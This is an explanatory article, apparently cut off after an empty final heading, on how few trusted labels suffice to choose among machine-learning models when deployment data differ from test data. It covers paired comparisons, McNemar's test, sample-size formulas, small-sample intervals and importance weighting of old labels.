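# How few labelled examples are enough to rank candidate models before deployment on shifted data

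## Choosing a model when deployment data differ from test data

Model selection under distribution shift is the problem of choosing among trained machine-learning models when their test data differ from the data they will process in use. A hospital may have to choose between image classifiers that other hospitals trained on images from different scanners. A company may have to choose among four chatbots that did well in English for a new market where customers write in Portuguese. Inputs from the new setting are usually plentiful, but trusted answers for them are scarce because a radiologist or a trained reviewer has to supply each one, and the budget often covers only tens or hundreds. The practical question is how to use those few answers to pick the right model.

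The finished models are the *candidates*, and nobody retrains them during the audit. The unlabelled inputs from the place of deployment form the *target pool*. They come from the target distribution, while the old test data come from the source distribution. An *audit label* is a trusted judgment, usually a human expert's, of the right answer to an input or of the quality or harmfulness of an output. A candidate's *risk* is its average loss on the target distribution:

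R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Here x is an input from the target distribution, y is the right answer, f(x) is the candidate's output, and ℓ is the loss, which measures how bad that output is. With right-or-wrong scoring, the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so the risk is the error rate. The *gap* between two candidates is the difference in their risks.

In an invented example, two classifiers, A and B, sort messages to a chatbot into harmful and harmless requests. The old test data are mostly short questions, but in the new deployment half of the messages are long, with whole documents pasted in.

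| Messages | Share of old test data | Share of target pool | Both wrong | Only A wrong | Only B wrong | A's error rate | B's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 50% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Long | 10% | 50% | 14% | 1% | 13% | 15% | 27% |
| All, old mix | | | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 5.4% |
| All, target mix | | | 8% | 2% | 7% | 10% | 15% |

B looks slightly better on the old data, but A is 5 points better on the target distribution. The 8 percent of target messages that both classifiers get wrong don't affect this gap. It comes entirely from the *discordant examples*, which one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong. Only A is right on 7 percent of target messages and only B is right on 2 percent, so the gap is 7 − 2 = 5 points.

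Anyone who relies on the old ranking here deploys B and incurs a *regret* of 5 points. Regret is how much worse the chosen candidate is than the best one. Audit labels reduce this risk but don't eliminate it, because a small random sample may contain mostly messages that suit B. The *misselection probability* is the chance that the procedure picks a candidate that is not the best. With two candidates, the average regret is the misselection probability times the gap between them, so a procedure that picks B one time in ten has an average regret of half a point.

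### What the auditor wants to know

The number of labels an audit needs depends on its goal. Finding the best candidate is hard when the runner-up is close. A fairly small random sample reveals a 5-point lead, but a few hundred labels will rarely separate two leading candidates that differ by 0.2 points. Often, though, the auditor would accept any candidate within one point of the best. The audit then doesn't have to resolve near-ties, which take the most labels.

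Ranking all the candidates correctly is much harder than finding the best one. With twelve candidates, all 66 pairs must be in the right order. In *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, Pollet and McDermott (2026) compared twelve algorithms for health records in four settings, which combined two datasets with two families of prediction tasks. The same algorithm came first in all four settings and the same three filled the bottom three places, but the order of the other eight changed.

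Kendall's tau is a common measure of how closely two complete rankings agree. It equals 1 − 2d, where d is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for tables that contain text, estimates a tau of about 0.86 between two benchmarks of 54 datasets each, so the two would still rank about 7 percent of model pairs in opposite order.

*Certification* means showing that a model's failure rate is below a stated limit. The best candidate can still fail this test, as classifier A does when the limit is 5 percent. Most of A's failure rate comes from shared errors, which did not affect the gap between the models, and an auditor who labels only examples on which the models disagree will miss them. When the limit is very low, as it is for rare harms, certification can need far more labels than the comparison did.

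### Kinds of shift

The source and target distributions can differ in several ways, and the difference decides how much the old labels are still worth. Write p for the source distribution and q for the target. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists the main kinds as changes to one factor of the joint distribution of inputs x and answers y:

- **Covariate shift**, p(x)p(y|x) → q(x)p(y|x). The inputs change and the right answer to any given input stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, has a classifier that learned cats and dogs from photographs and then meets cartoons. The example of A and B is also a covariate shift, as long as reviewers would label the same message the same way in both places.
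- **Label shift**, p(x|y)p(y) → p(x|y)q(y). The classes keep their appearance and change their proportions. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, imposed such a change on images of white blood cells by resampling a balanced test set until neutrophils, the commonest type in blood, dominated it.
- **Concept shift**, p(x)p(y|x) → p(x)q(y|x). The inputs stay the same and the right answers change. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the case of a sudden change in loan policy, after which a bank may turn down an applicant whom it would have accepted the month before.

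Concept shift is the most awkward of these for an auditor because, in its pure form, it leaves the inputs unchanged, so no amount of unlabelled data will reveal it. In the extreme case, every correct label in a two-class task flips, and the best candidate becomes the worst while the target pool looks the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), which studies the related task of estimating class proportions, calls concept shift the hardest type, and its authors knew of no quantification method designed to counter it.

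Real deployments usually involve several kinds of shift at once. *Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (Hanson and Jha, 2026) uses three collections of images from capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a small camera. The collections differ in camera, clinic, mix of findings and annotation rules, so all three kinds of shift are present. A random sample of audit labels from the target pool works for any mixture of shifts, provided that the expert follows the annotation rules used where the model will be deployed. Methods that reuse old labels need an assumption about which factor stayed fixed.

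### What one audit label pays for

Some tasks have a reference answer, such as whether a cell is a lymphocyte or a message is harmful. An expert labels each input once, and that label can be used to score every candidate. The scores fit in a table with a row for each candidate and a column for each input, with a 1 where the candidate is right and a 0 where it is wrong. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such tables with up to 4,200 rows. Because each label fills a whole column, a hundred labels yield 200 scores for two candidates and 2,000 for twenty, at the same labelling cost.

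When models produce free text, the number of judgments needed grows with the number of candidates. Eight chatbots give eight different answers to the same request for advice, and reviewers learn little about the other seven by judging one. A hundred prompts therefore need 800 judgments. If reviewers compare outputs two at a time, each prompt has 28 pairs, and judging them all takes 2,800 comparisons.

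In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) asked 40 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to name the object in a photograph in one or two words. Each photograph came with the object's name, but the models' wording varied, so another language model judged any answer that did not match the name. The 960 target photographs alone produced 38,400 answers, far more than anyone would read. The judge agreed with Mohammad and Younis's own reading on 95 percent of the 300 answers they checked.

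When candidates output a class, the auditor can see where they disagree before collecting any labels. If two candidates give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so labelling that example doesn't help compare them. A and B disagree on 9 percent of target messages, and because there are only two classes, exactly one of them is right on each of those messages. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) introduces CODA, a method that uses this kind of information to compare many candidates at once. It keeps updating the probability that each candidate is the best, and asks the expert to label the example likely to be most informative about those probabilities.

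Free-text outputs from different models nearly always differ in wording, and the wording alone does not show which output is better, so disagreement between models is a poor guide to which inputs to label. Automated judgments, which cost less than human ones, become more attractive, as do statistical models that build a ranking from paired comparisons. Random sampling and stopping rules still work, but the auditor has to measure the labelling budget in judgments rather than inputs.

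### Whether old rankings survive

If models always kept their ranking when the data changed, an auditor could choose the best model on the source data without labelling any deployment data. In image classification, rankings have held very well. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports results on a rebuilt test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On one version of the new set, the thirteen leading models each lost between 0.5 and 1.0 points of accuracy, and none moved more than one place in the ranking.

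Miller, Taori and colleagues extended the finding to many more models and shifts in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). Across 1,060 models that classify small images, rescaled accuracy on the old test set accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation in rescaled accuracy on a new one. They found similar linear relationships for satellite images sorted by region and year.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset meant to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, with different classes, another image source and no human annotators. Nine well-known network designs ranked in the same order on both datasets. But Salaudeen and Hardt trained each design from scratch on the new data, so their result applies to designs and not to the finished models that an auditor has. The same limit applies to the health-record results of Pollet and McDermott, who found that 76 to 92 percent of pairwise comparisons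 agreed between settings. In *SHELF* (2026), 24 embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, ranked almost alike on two collections of real texts, with a correlation of 0.958.

Rankings from the original test data have been less reliable for medical images. Miller and colleagues found an exception to their straight-line relationship between accuracy on original and shifted data. On tissue slides, models with 95 percent accuracy at the source hospitals ranged from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent at a new hospital.

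Hanson and Jha trained eleven image networks in the same way on one capsule-endoscopy collection, Kvasir-Capsule, then tested them on two others, CV2024 and the German collection Galar. They restricted all scores to eight shared classes. FocalNet-Base ranked eighth on Kvasir-Capsule and second on Galar. ConvNeXt-Base ranked seventh on Kvasir-Capsule, ninth on Galar and first on CV2024. Spearman's correlation between two rankings is 1 if their order is the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It was 0.700 between Kvasir-Capsule and Galar, and 0.191 between Kvasir-Capsule and CV2024.

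Some of that change in order is noise. Rankings from the two halves of the source data correlate at only 0.573, and on the source's own eleven-class scoring, the networks in seventh, eighth and ninth place are within 0.0015 of one another on a scale from 0 to 1. With only eleven networks, the true correlation could also be moderately high even though the measured one is 0.191. The study is therefore weak evidence that the shift itself changed the order, but good evidence that the source ranking was a poor guide, which matters more than the cause to someone choosing a model.

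Noise in the target scores is a poorer explanation for the blood-cell results. Sharma and Tapadiva tested 15 pretrained image encoders, each with a simple classifier trained on one laboratory's images. The problem starts with the scores on that laboratory's own test images, which ranged only from 0.98 to 0.997 and so gave almost no basis for ranking the encoders. DinoBloom-L ranked first on those images but tenth on the most shifted of three other collections, where it scored 0.552 against 0.704 for the best encoder. The confidence interval for that difference excludes zero, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.27. When each of the four collections served in turn as the source, the best encoder on the source was not the best on the target in 8 of 12 pairings.

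Better source data would not solve the problem in general. A score that gives each model one number, whatever the target, ranks any two models the same way on every target. If the models swap order between two targets, the score is wrong on one of them. Mohammad and Younis conclude that the number of pairs that swap is a lower bound on the ranking errors of every such score. For the two message classifiers, let s be the share of long messages. A's error rate in percent is 5 + 10s and B's is 3 + 24s, so the two are equal at s = 1/7, or about 14 percent. B is better on the old test data, where s is 10 percent, and A is better on the target pool, where s is 50 percent. More old labels would only confirm more precisely that B is better on the old mix.

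The ranking of models can change when the data change. Mohammad and Younis ranked 18 vision-language models by their errors on questions about random objects, and again by how often they reported an absent object that the scene suggested, such as a remote control in a living room. The two rankings correlated at −0.15.

An average over a large target set can hide subsets in which models rank differently. On chest X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between source and target accuracy across models. Yet within a subset that made up most of the target set (55,000 of roughly 71,000 images), the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on the source tended to do worse there. They found the subset by optimisation, so it may not resemble the data from any actual hospital, but the negative correlation also held for models not used in the search.

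Evidence is mixed on whether language models keep their ranking across benchmarks and domains. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites an analysis of AI agents in which correlations between rankings on six benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. *CoEval* (2026) compared six language models in four domains. The average Kendall's tau between domains was only 0.19, and the model that led the pooled ranking came first in just one domain. Automated judges scored the models, so they may account for some of the disagreement.

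Whether a ranking on test data holds on deployment data seems to depend on two things. The first is whether the shift affects the features on which the candidates differ. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that most popular test sets leave intact the misleading shortcuts that models rely on, and that the linear relationship between test accuracy and accuracy on shifted data disappears once a shift changes them. The second is how far apart the candidates were on the test data. A correlation over a thousand models, some of them hardly trained, is little help in ranking two finalists that passed the same screening. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the question-answering ranking from public data correlated at 0.877 with a ranking that added internal data, but about 41 percent of models still moved five or more places,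 with more movement near the top.

An old ranking can help to discard very weak candidates, but even a shortlist carries some risk. An auditor who had kept only the top five models on Kvasir-Capsule would have discarded the second-best model on Galar. There is little evidence on how much better the methods that use a few target labels perform. *AgentSSL* (2026) points out that researchers have typically tested these methods on candidates produced by a single fine-tuning procedure, whereas many auditors will have to compare a wider range of models.

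## How many randomly chosen examples are needed

The simplest audit is to draw examples at random from the target pool, get an audit label for each, score every candidate on them and pick the one with the fewest errors. This works under any kind of shift and needs neither old labels nor automated judges, so it is the baseline that any label-saving method has to beat.

### Scoring both candidates on the same examples

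With two candidates, each labelled example gets a score of +1 if only the first candidate is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average score over N examples estimates the gap. The precision of that estimate depends on the variance of the scores:

σ² = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The correlation ρ is 0 if the candidates err independently, and it rises as they fail on more of the same examples. The last term is how much pairing, or scoring both candidates on the same examples, reduces the variance. A hard example lowers both scores, so its effect cancels in the difference. The variance also equals d − gap², where d is the share of discordant examples, those that only one candidate gets right.

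The message classifiers A and B differ by 5 points and have 9 percent discordant examples, so their variance is 0.09 − 0.0025 = 0.0875. They are an easy pair to compare because both are fairly accurate and they usually agree. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, works through a harder case with the same gap, in which the accuracies are 65 and 60 percent and the correlation is 0.3. Suppose that these figures belong to two classifiers, C and D, that decide whether a chatbot's reply follows company policy:

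| | D right | D wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| C right | 46% | 19% | 65% |
| C wrong | 14% | 21% | 35% |
| All | 60% | 40% | 100% |

About 33 percent of the examples are discordant, and the variance is about 0.327.

Over many random samples, the estimated gap varies around the true gap in a roughly normal distribution with standard deviation σ/√N, the *standard error*. The auditor picks the wrong candidate when the estimate has the wrong sign, so

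misselection probability ≈ Φ(−gap × √N / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With 100 labels, the standard error for C and D is 5.7 points, a little more than the gap itself, and the auditor picks C about 81 percent of the time. If the gap were only one point, the better model would win about 57 percent of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin. The average regret would be smaller, though: about 0.4 points, against almost a full point when the gap is five.

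Solving for N gives the number of labels needed for a chosen reliability:

N = (z × σ / gap)²

The value of z is 0.84 for a correct pick 80 percent of the time, 1.28 for 90 percent and 1.64 for 95 percent. The last row of this table gives the number for a conventional significance test.

| Goal | Labels for A and B | Labels for C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Right pick 80% of the time | 25 | 93 |
| Right pick 90% of the time | 57 | 215 |
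| Right pick 95% of the time | 95 | 354 |
| Significance test (5% two-sided, 80% power) | 275 | 1,028 |

Both pairs are five points apart, but ranking C and D takes 3.7 times as many labels because they disagree on more examples. The gap matters even more, since N grows with its inverse square, so halving the gap quadruples the number of labels.

A correlation of 0.3 is a cautious assumption for language models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to the variance of one model's score. For two models of similar accuracy, that implies a correlation near 0.5. With that correlation, about 154 labels would give a 90 percent chance of picking C, instead of 215.

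Language models add another source of noise, because the same model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Wang found that this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, and that averaging over several attempts removes much of it. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark with only 164 questions, the difference between a typical pair of models has to reach 11 points to be significant at the 5 percent level if the analyst ignores the pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging. Averaging takes extra computing time. It needs no extra labels if one reference answer can be used to score every attempt, but otherwise a person has to judge each one.

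### McNemar's test

The standard significance test for two models scored right or wrong on the same examples dates from 1947 and bears the name of the psychologist Quinn McNemar. Let b be the number of examples that only the first model gets right and c the number that only the second gets right. If the models are equally accurate, each discordant example is as likely to favour one as the other, like a fair coin. The test asks whether the split between b and c is too uneven for a fair coin:

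z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The statistic is significant at the 5 percent level if its absolute value is above 1.96. Kotawala gives a borderline case from HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning with 10,042 questions. Only Gemma-7B was right on 295 questions, and only Llama-3-8B was right on 249. The statistic is therefore 46/√544, or 1.97, just above the threshold.

The formula doesn't use the other 9,498 questions, which the models both got right or both got wrong. In a random sample, about two thirds of the labels for C and D and 91 percent of those for A and B go to examples like these, which is the argument for labelling only the examples on which the models disagree.

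The share of discordant examples, d, also determines how small a gap a test set of N examples can reveal. At a stricter significance level of 1 percent and with 80 percent power, the smallest detectable gap is about 3.42√(d/N). *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages for systems that route requests, has 322 test items. Its five best systems disagree on 3.6 percent of items on average, so the smallest detectable gap between them is about 3.6 points, while the largest observed gap is 2.8 points. A single language has only about 26 items, so two systems that disagree on a quarter of them would have to differ by 34 points for the benchmark to detect the difference.

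### Why choosing takes fewer labels than testing

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a gap of a given size. The number of examples for a test is

N* = ((z for the error rate + z for the power) × σ / gap)²

For a two-sided error rate of 5 percent and 80 percent power, the two values are 1.96 and 0.84. Comparing C and D then requires 1,028 examples, about eleven times the 93 that give an 80 percent chance of picking the better model.

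A test declares a winner only if the observed gap is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80 percent of the time, the true gap has to be 2.80 standard errors. An auditor who simply picks the leader only needs the observed gap to have the right sign, which happens 80 percent of the time when the true gap is 0.84 standard errors. The number of examples needed is proportional to the squares of these two figures, 7.85 and 0.71, so the test needs about eleven times as many.

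The higher bar protects against declaring a winner when the two models are equally good. This mistake does no harm to someone who has to deploy one of them, since either would be fine. Hong, Fan and Luo (2020) explain this in *Review on Ranking and Selection* using the two errors a test can make, a false alarm and a missed difference. In a choice between two options, a false alarm for one is a missed difference for the other, so the procedure has only one error rate to control.

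No fixed number of labels can guarantee picking the best model if its lead over the next best may be arbitrarily small. In 1954 the statistician Robert Bechhofer addressed this by having the user choose the smallest difference worth detecting. Smaller differences fall in the *indifference zone*, and the guarantee applies only when the best model's lead is larger than the chosen difference.

The error rates usually chosen for statistical tests are conventions. *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules* (Manski and Tetenov, 2015) quotes international guidance for drug trials, which puts the false-alarm rate at 5 percent or less and the rate of missed differences at 10 to 20 percent. The paper proposes choosing a sample size that keeps the average regret below a tolerable amount, whatever the true difference. The same reasoning applies to models. If σ stays near its value for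 C and D, the average regret with 100 random labels peaks at just under one point, when the gap is about 4.3 points. An auditor who can accept an average loss of one point could stop at 100 labels.

Manski and Tetenov's later study, *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs* (2020), calculated what happens when doctors use a significance test to choose a treatment. In one scenario, a new drug lowers mortality from 25 to 20 percent, and about 100 trial patients receive each treatment. Doctors who pick the treatment with the better result choose the new drug 78.8 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for those who wait for a significant result. Over all possible mortality rates, the highest average regret from picking the leader with 100 patients per treatment is 1.2 points. A rule based on the test needs 4,000 patients per treatment to do about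 as well. Similarly, with 100 labels, C comes out ahead of D about 81 percent of the time but significantly ahead only about 14 percent of the time.

*Smaller clinical trials for decision making* reaches a compatible result by reanalysing real data from a completed trial at smaller sample sizes. As the sample shrank, the trial's main result was more likely to lose statistical significance, but the conclusion about whether to adopt the treatment hardly changed.

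These comparisons assume that the options start on an equal footing. Manski and Tetenov defend that assumption for Covid-19 partly because trials had not validated standard care either. The assumption is harder to defend when D is already in use, its failures are well understood and a switch would be expensive. The auditor then has a reason to demand strong evidence for C. A developer who wants to publish that C beats D also needs a test, because readers will take the claim as a finding about the models.

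An auditor may instead want to show that two models are about equally accurate, for instance a compressed model and its original. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculates how many items it takes to show that two accuracies lie within 2 points of each other, and the median is 1,855. The number depends on how often compression changes whether an answer is right. The difficulty of the questions matters little in itself. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, needs 2,164 items, while GPQA, a harder science test, needs 749. For two models that disagree as often as C and D, the number would be about 7,000.

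### More than two candidates

Each additional candidate increases the chance that an inferior model will score highest on the sample. Suppose C has nine rivals, each five points behind and each paired with C as D is. The probability that at least one overtakes C is at most the sum of the nine separate probabilities (the *union bound*, or Bonferroni correction). To keep that sum at 10 percent, each rival's probability of overtaking C must be no more than 1.1 percent. That raises z from 1.28 to 2.29 and the number of labels needed from 215 to about 685.

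When the same labelled examples can be used to score every candidate, going from two candidates to ten therefore triples the number of labels needed. Going to a hundred would raise it to only about 1,250, because z grows slowly as the permitted error shrinks.

The bound is somewhat pessimistic because the nine comparisons overlap. If C happens to do badly on the sample, all nine rivals gain together. Bechhofer's procedure takes this into account. In the version that Hong and colleagues describe, each option gets its own n independent measurements with variance s², and the required number is

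n = 2h²s² / δ²

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and h comes from the distribution of the largest of several correlated normal variables. When the candidates share their examples, the paired variance σ² takes the place of 2s². For ten candidates and a 90 percent chance of a right pick, h is about 2.11, which gives roughly 580 labels instead of 685.

Both figures are for the worst case outside the indifference zone, where every rival is exactly five points behind the best model. Rivals further behind are less likely to outscore it, so a typical set of candidates needs fewer labels. If some rivals are closer than five points, one of them may well be picked, but the probability of picking a model five or more points worse than the best stays below 10 percent as long as the variances are no larger than assumed.

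Requiring statistical significance also lowers the chance of choosing the best option. Manski and Tetenov simulated a trial with 1,500 patients and five treatments, whose mortality rates ran from 15 to 35 percent. Choosing the treatment with the best result was correct 93 percent of the time. Choosing by a test that compared each new treatment with standard care, with a correction for the number of comparisons, was correct 70.6 percent of the time.

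### How many published rankings meet the standard

Kotawala applied the formula for N* to public leaderboards of language models. N* is the number of examples a test needs to detect the observed gap between models at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power. The *resolution ratio*, N/N*, divides the number of examples in the benchmark by N*. A ratio below 1 means that the benchmark is too small to detect a gap of that size reliably, but it doesn't mean that the models are equal.

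The first data set has 40 comparisons between pairs of models, drawn from five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Open LLM Leaderboard tasks. The ratio is below 1 in 11 comparisons, so those gaps are unresolved. They include all seven gaps of up to 2 points and four of the ten between 2 and 5 points. Every gap above 5 points is resolved. The HellaSwag gap is barely significant but unresolved, because reliably detecting a gap that small would take 20,255 questions and the benchmark has 10,042.

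The second data set covers the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between adjacent models are unresolved, so the order of near-equal models is still partly luck even with a test set about a hundred times the size of many audits.

Kotawala tested the formula by resampling. For three pairs of models with gaps between 6 and 10 points, samples of size N* detected the gap in 80 to 83 percent of a thousand trials, close to the intended 80 percent.

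**Savings from pairing.** An analyst who treats the two models' scores as independent instead of paired would need a median of 2.15 times as many examples across the 40 comparisons. The factor ranges from 1.33 to 5.39 and is close to 1/(1 − ρ), so it is largest for models that fail on the same examples. For C and D, it is 1.43, which raises the number needed from 1,028 to 1,468. Drawing a separate random sample of that size for each model would mean labelling 2,936 examples.

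**Adjusting calculator results for pairing.** Many power calculators handle only independent samples, and a user may try to adjust the result for pairing by multiplying it by 1 − ρ. Kotawala compared five formulas and programs on the figures for C and D. Three of them (Cohen's textbook formula, G*Power and the R package pwr) give 736 examples per model, which the adjustment reduces to 515. The correct number is 1,028. The calculators' results are correct for what they calculate, but the adjustment should be applied to the variance of the difference between two models, and 736 reflects the variance of one. With 515 examples, the test would detect the gap only about half the time. Kotawala shows that this mistake is easy to make, but not how often published evaluations contain it.

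**Clustering.** The formula assumes independent examples. If examples come in groups, such as questions on one subject or messages from one customer, and the gap differs between groups, the required number grows by the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average group size, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar the paired differences are within a group. When Kotawala grouped the MMLU-Pro questions by their 14 subjects, the number of unresolved pairs of neighbouring models rose from four to six out of nine. The fourth and fifth models are 6.6 points apart, and under the plain formula 433 questions are enough to tell them apart. But a few subjects account for most of the gap, so the corrected figure is 13,621. Fourteen groups are few for such an estimate, and other ways of grouping the questions gave from five to nine unresolved pairs.

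An audit that draws single examples at random from the whole target pool largely avoids this problem. The auditor needs the correction when labelling whole conversations or documents, or when drawing conclusions about customers or hospitals outside the pool. Even then, small groups add only modestly to the number of labels needed. With ten messages from each customer and an ICC of 0.036, the high value for the fourth and fifth models, the design effect is 1.32 and the test of C against D would need about 1,360 labels.

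An ordinary test loses its stated error rate if the analyst checks the result after every label and stops as soon as it is significant. An anytime-valid test keeps that error rate but needs stronger evidence. On MMLU-Pro, Kotawala's version needed 2.15 times as many examples and left five of nine pairs unresolved. It also left 14 of the 40 comparisons unresolved, as did a Bonferroni correction for 40 tests. In simulations of two pairs with a real gap, the anytime-valid test stopped on average after 1.8 to 2.3 times N*, which would mean roughly 1,900 to 2,400 labels for C and D. These figures are for significance testing, which requires strong evidence, and sequential methods for choosing a model may need far fewer labels.

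### When the labels number only a few dozen

All the label counts above use the normal approximation, which is poor for very small samples. This doesn't affect the pick, since the auditor still takes the model with the fewest errors, but ties become common. In about a fifth of random samples of 25 messages, A and B would make the same number of errors, and the auditor would have to choose at random. The larger problem is how confident the auditor can be in the result.

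Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies a normal approximation for large samples. They simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and counted how often each interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, nominal 95 percent intervals contained it 92.5 percent of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. Bootstrap intervals, computed by resampling the observed data, also fell short of 95 percent.

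The failure is most obvious when a model makes no errors. If it gets 30 out of 30 examples right, the estimated variance is zero and the interval for its error rate runs from 0 to 0 percent, as if the model could never fail. The *Wilson interval* avoids this by using the variance at each possible error rate instead of at the observed one:

(p̂ + z²/2N ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N)

Here p̂ is the observed error rate and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With no errors in 30 examples, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 11.4 percent. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, has an upper end of 11.6 percent and tends to be wider than necessary. A Bayesian analysis that starts with all error rates equally likely gives a Beta(1 + errors, 1 + correct answers) distribution for the error rate and, for the same 30 examples, an interval from 0.1 to 11.2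 percent. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval.

The normal interval for the gap between two models can also shrink to a single point. This would happen to A and B in about 6 percent of random samples of 30, because those samples would contain no discordant examples and the interval would include only zero. In the simulations of paired comparisons, only the Bayesian methods came close to their stated coverage in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method that treats the two accuracies and the correlation between the models as unknown. It draws 10,000 combinations of plausible values and weights each by how likely the observed scores would be if those values were true.

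McNemar's test is more reliable than these intervals. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the error rates of five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The plain version's false-alarm rate, nominally 5 percent, never exceeded 5.37 percent. This is compatible with the poor results for normal intervals, because the test calculates its variance by assuming the models are equally good, while the interval estimates its variance from the sample, and that estimate can be zero.

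The usual advice for small samples is an exact test, which calculates the probability that fair coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Fagerland and colleagues advise against it because it is too cautious. Its false-alarm rate never rose above 3.7 percent, so it misses real differences more often than necessary. They also advise against the *continuity-corrected* test, which subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c and behaves much like the exact test. The corrected test remains in use, for example in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which covers 19 models. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the *mid-p* test, which takes the exact two-sided p-value and subtracts the probability of the observed split. Its false-alarm rate did not exceed 5 percent in any scenario.

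If all five discordant examples favour C, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.063, the mid-p test 0.031 and the plain test 0.025. The exact test needed 49 pairs on average to detect a gap of 25 points with 80 percent power, the mid-p test 43 and the plain test 42.

A rule of thumb in *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* is to switch to the mid-p test when there are fewer than 20 discordant examples. That means fewer than about 60 labels for C and D, but up to about 220 for A and B because they disagree less often, so the total number of labels is a poor guide to whether a sample is small.

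When choosing between two models, the probability that one is better is often more useful than a p-value. A simple way to calculate it uses only the discordant examples. If every split of these examples between the two models is equally likely beforehand, the share that favours C has a Beta(1 + b, 1 + c) distribution after labelling. Suppose 100 labelled examples include 19 that only C gets right (b) and 14 that only D gets right (c). The difference is not close to significant on the mid-p test, but the probability that C is the better model is about 80 percent.

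## Importance weighting of old labels, and ranking with no new labels

Besides the target pool, the auditor usually has a labelled test set from the old setting, often with thousands of examples. The auditor can sometimes use the two together to choose between candidates before the expert labels anything new. Most methods for reusing the old labels assume covariate shift, in which only the inputs change.

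### Reweighting the old test set

If a kind of input is five times as common in deployment as in the old data, each old example of it should count five times. The *importance weight* of an input is the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions, w(x) = q(x)/p(x). Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, derive the estimate in a few lines:

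R(f) = ∫∫ ℓ(f(x), y) q(x) p(y|x) dy dx

= ∫∫ ℓ(f(x), y) × [q(x)/p(x)] × p(x) p(y|x) dy dx

= E_p[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)]

The first line uses the assumption that p(y|x) has not changed, and the second multiplies and divides by p(x). The result is an average over the source distribution, so n old labels are enough to estimate it:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

In the example of the two message classifiers, short messages fall from 90 to 50 percent of the total, so each gets a weight of 0.56. Long messages rise from 10 to 50 percent, so each gets a weight of 5. The weighted error rates average 10 percent for A and 15 percent for B, which are the true error rates on the target data. With 1,000 old labels, the auditor would pick B about 80 percent of the time without weights, but would pick A more than 99 percent of the time with them.

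This estimate is unbiased, but it needs the exact weights and can produce absurd values, such as an error rate above 100 percent when a small sample happens to contain many heavy examples. The *self-normalised* estimate, which *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) sets beside it, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

R̃(f) = Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) / Σ w(xᵢ)

Dividing the weighted estimate by the sum of the weights introduces a small bias that fades as n grows. The result stays between 0 and 100 percent, and it can be computed even if the weights are known only up to a constant factor. The division doesn't change the ranking, because the sum of the weights is the same for every candidate.

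A developer who is still choosing between training settings can apply the same correction to cross-validation, which trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, introduced this version. When it leaves out one example at a time, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ w(xⱼ) ℓ(f₋ⱼ(xⱼ), yⱼ)

where f₋ⱼ is the model trained without example j. It is almost unbiased, because training on n − 1 examples gives nearly the same risk as training on n. An auditor with finished candidates doesn't need the retraining. A weighted score on old examples is enough, provided that no candidate saw those examples in training.

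### What an old label is worth

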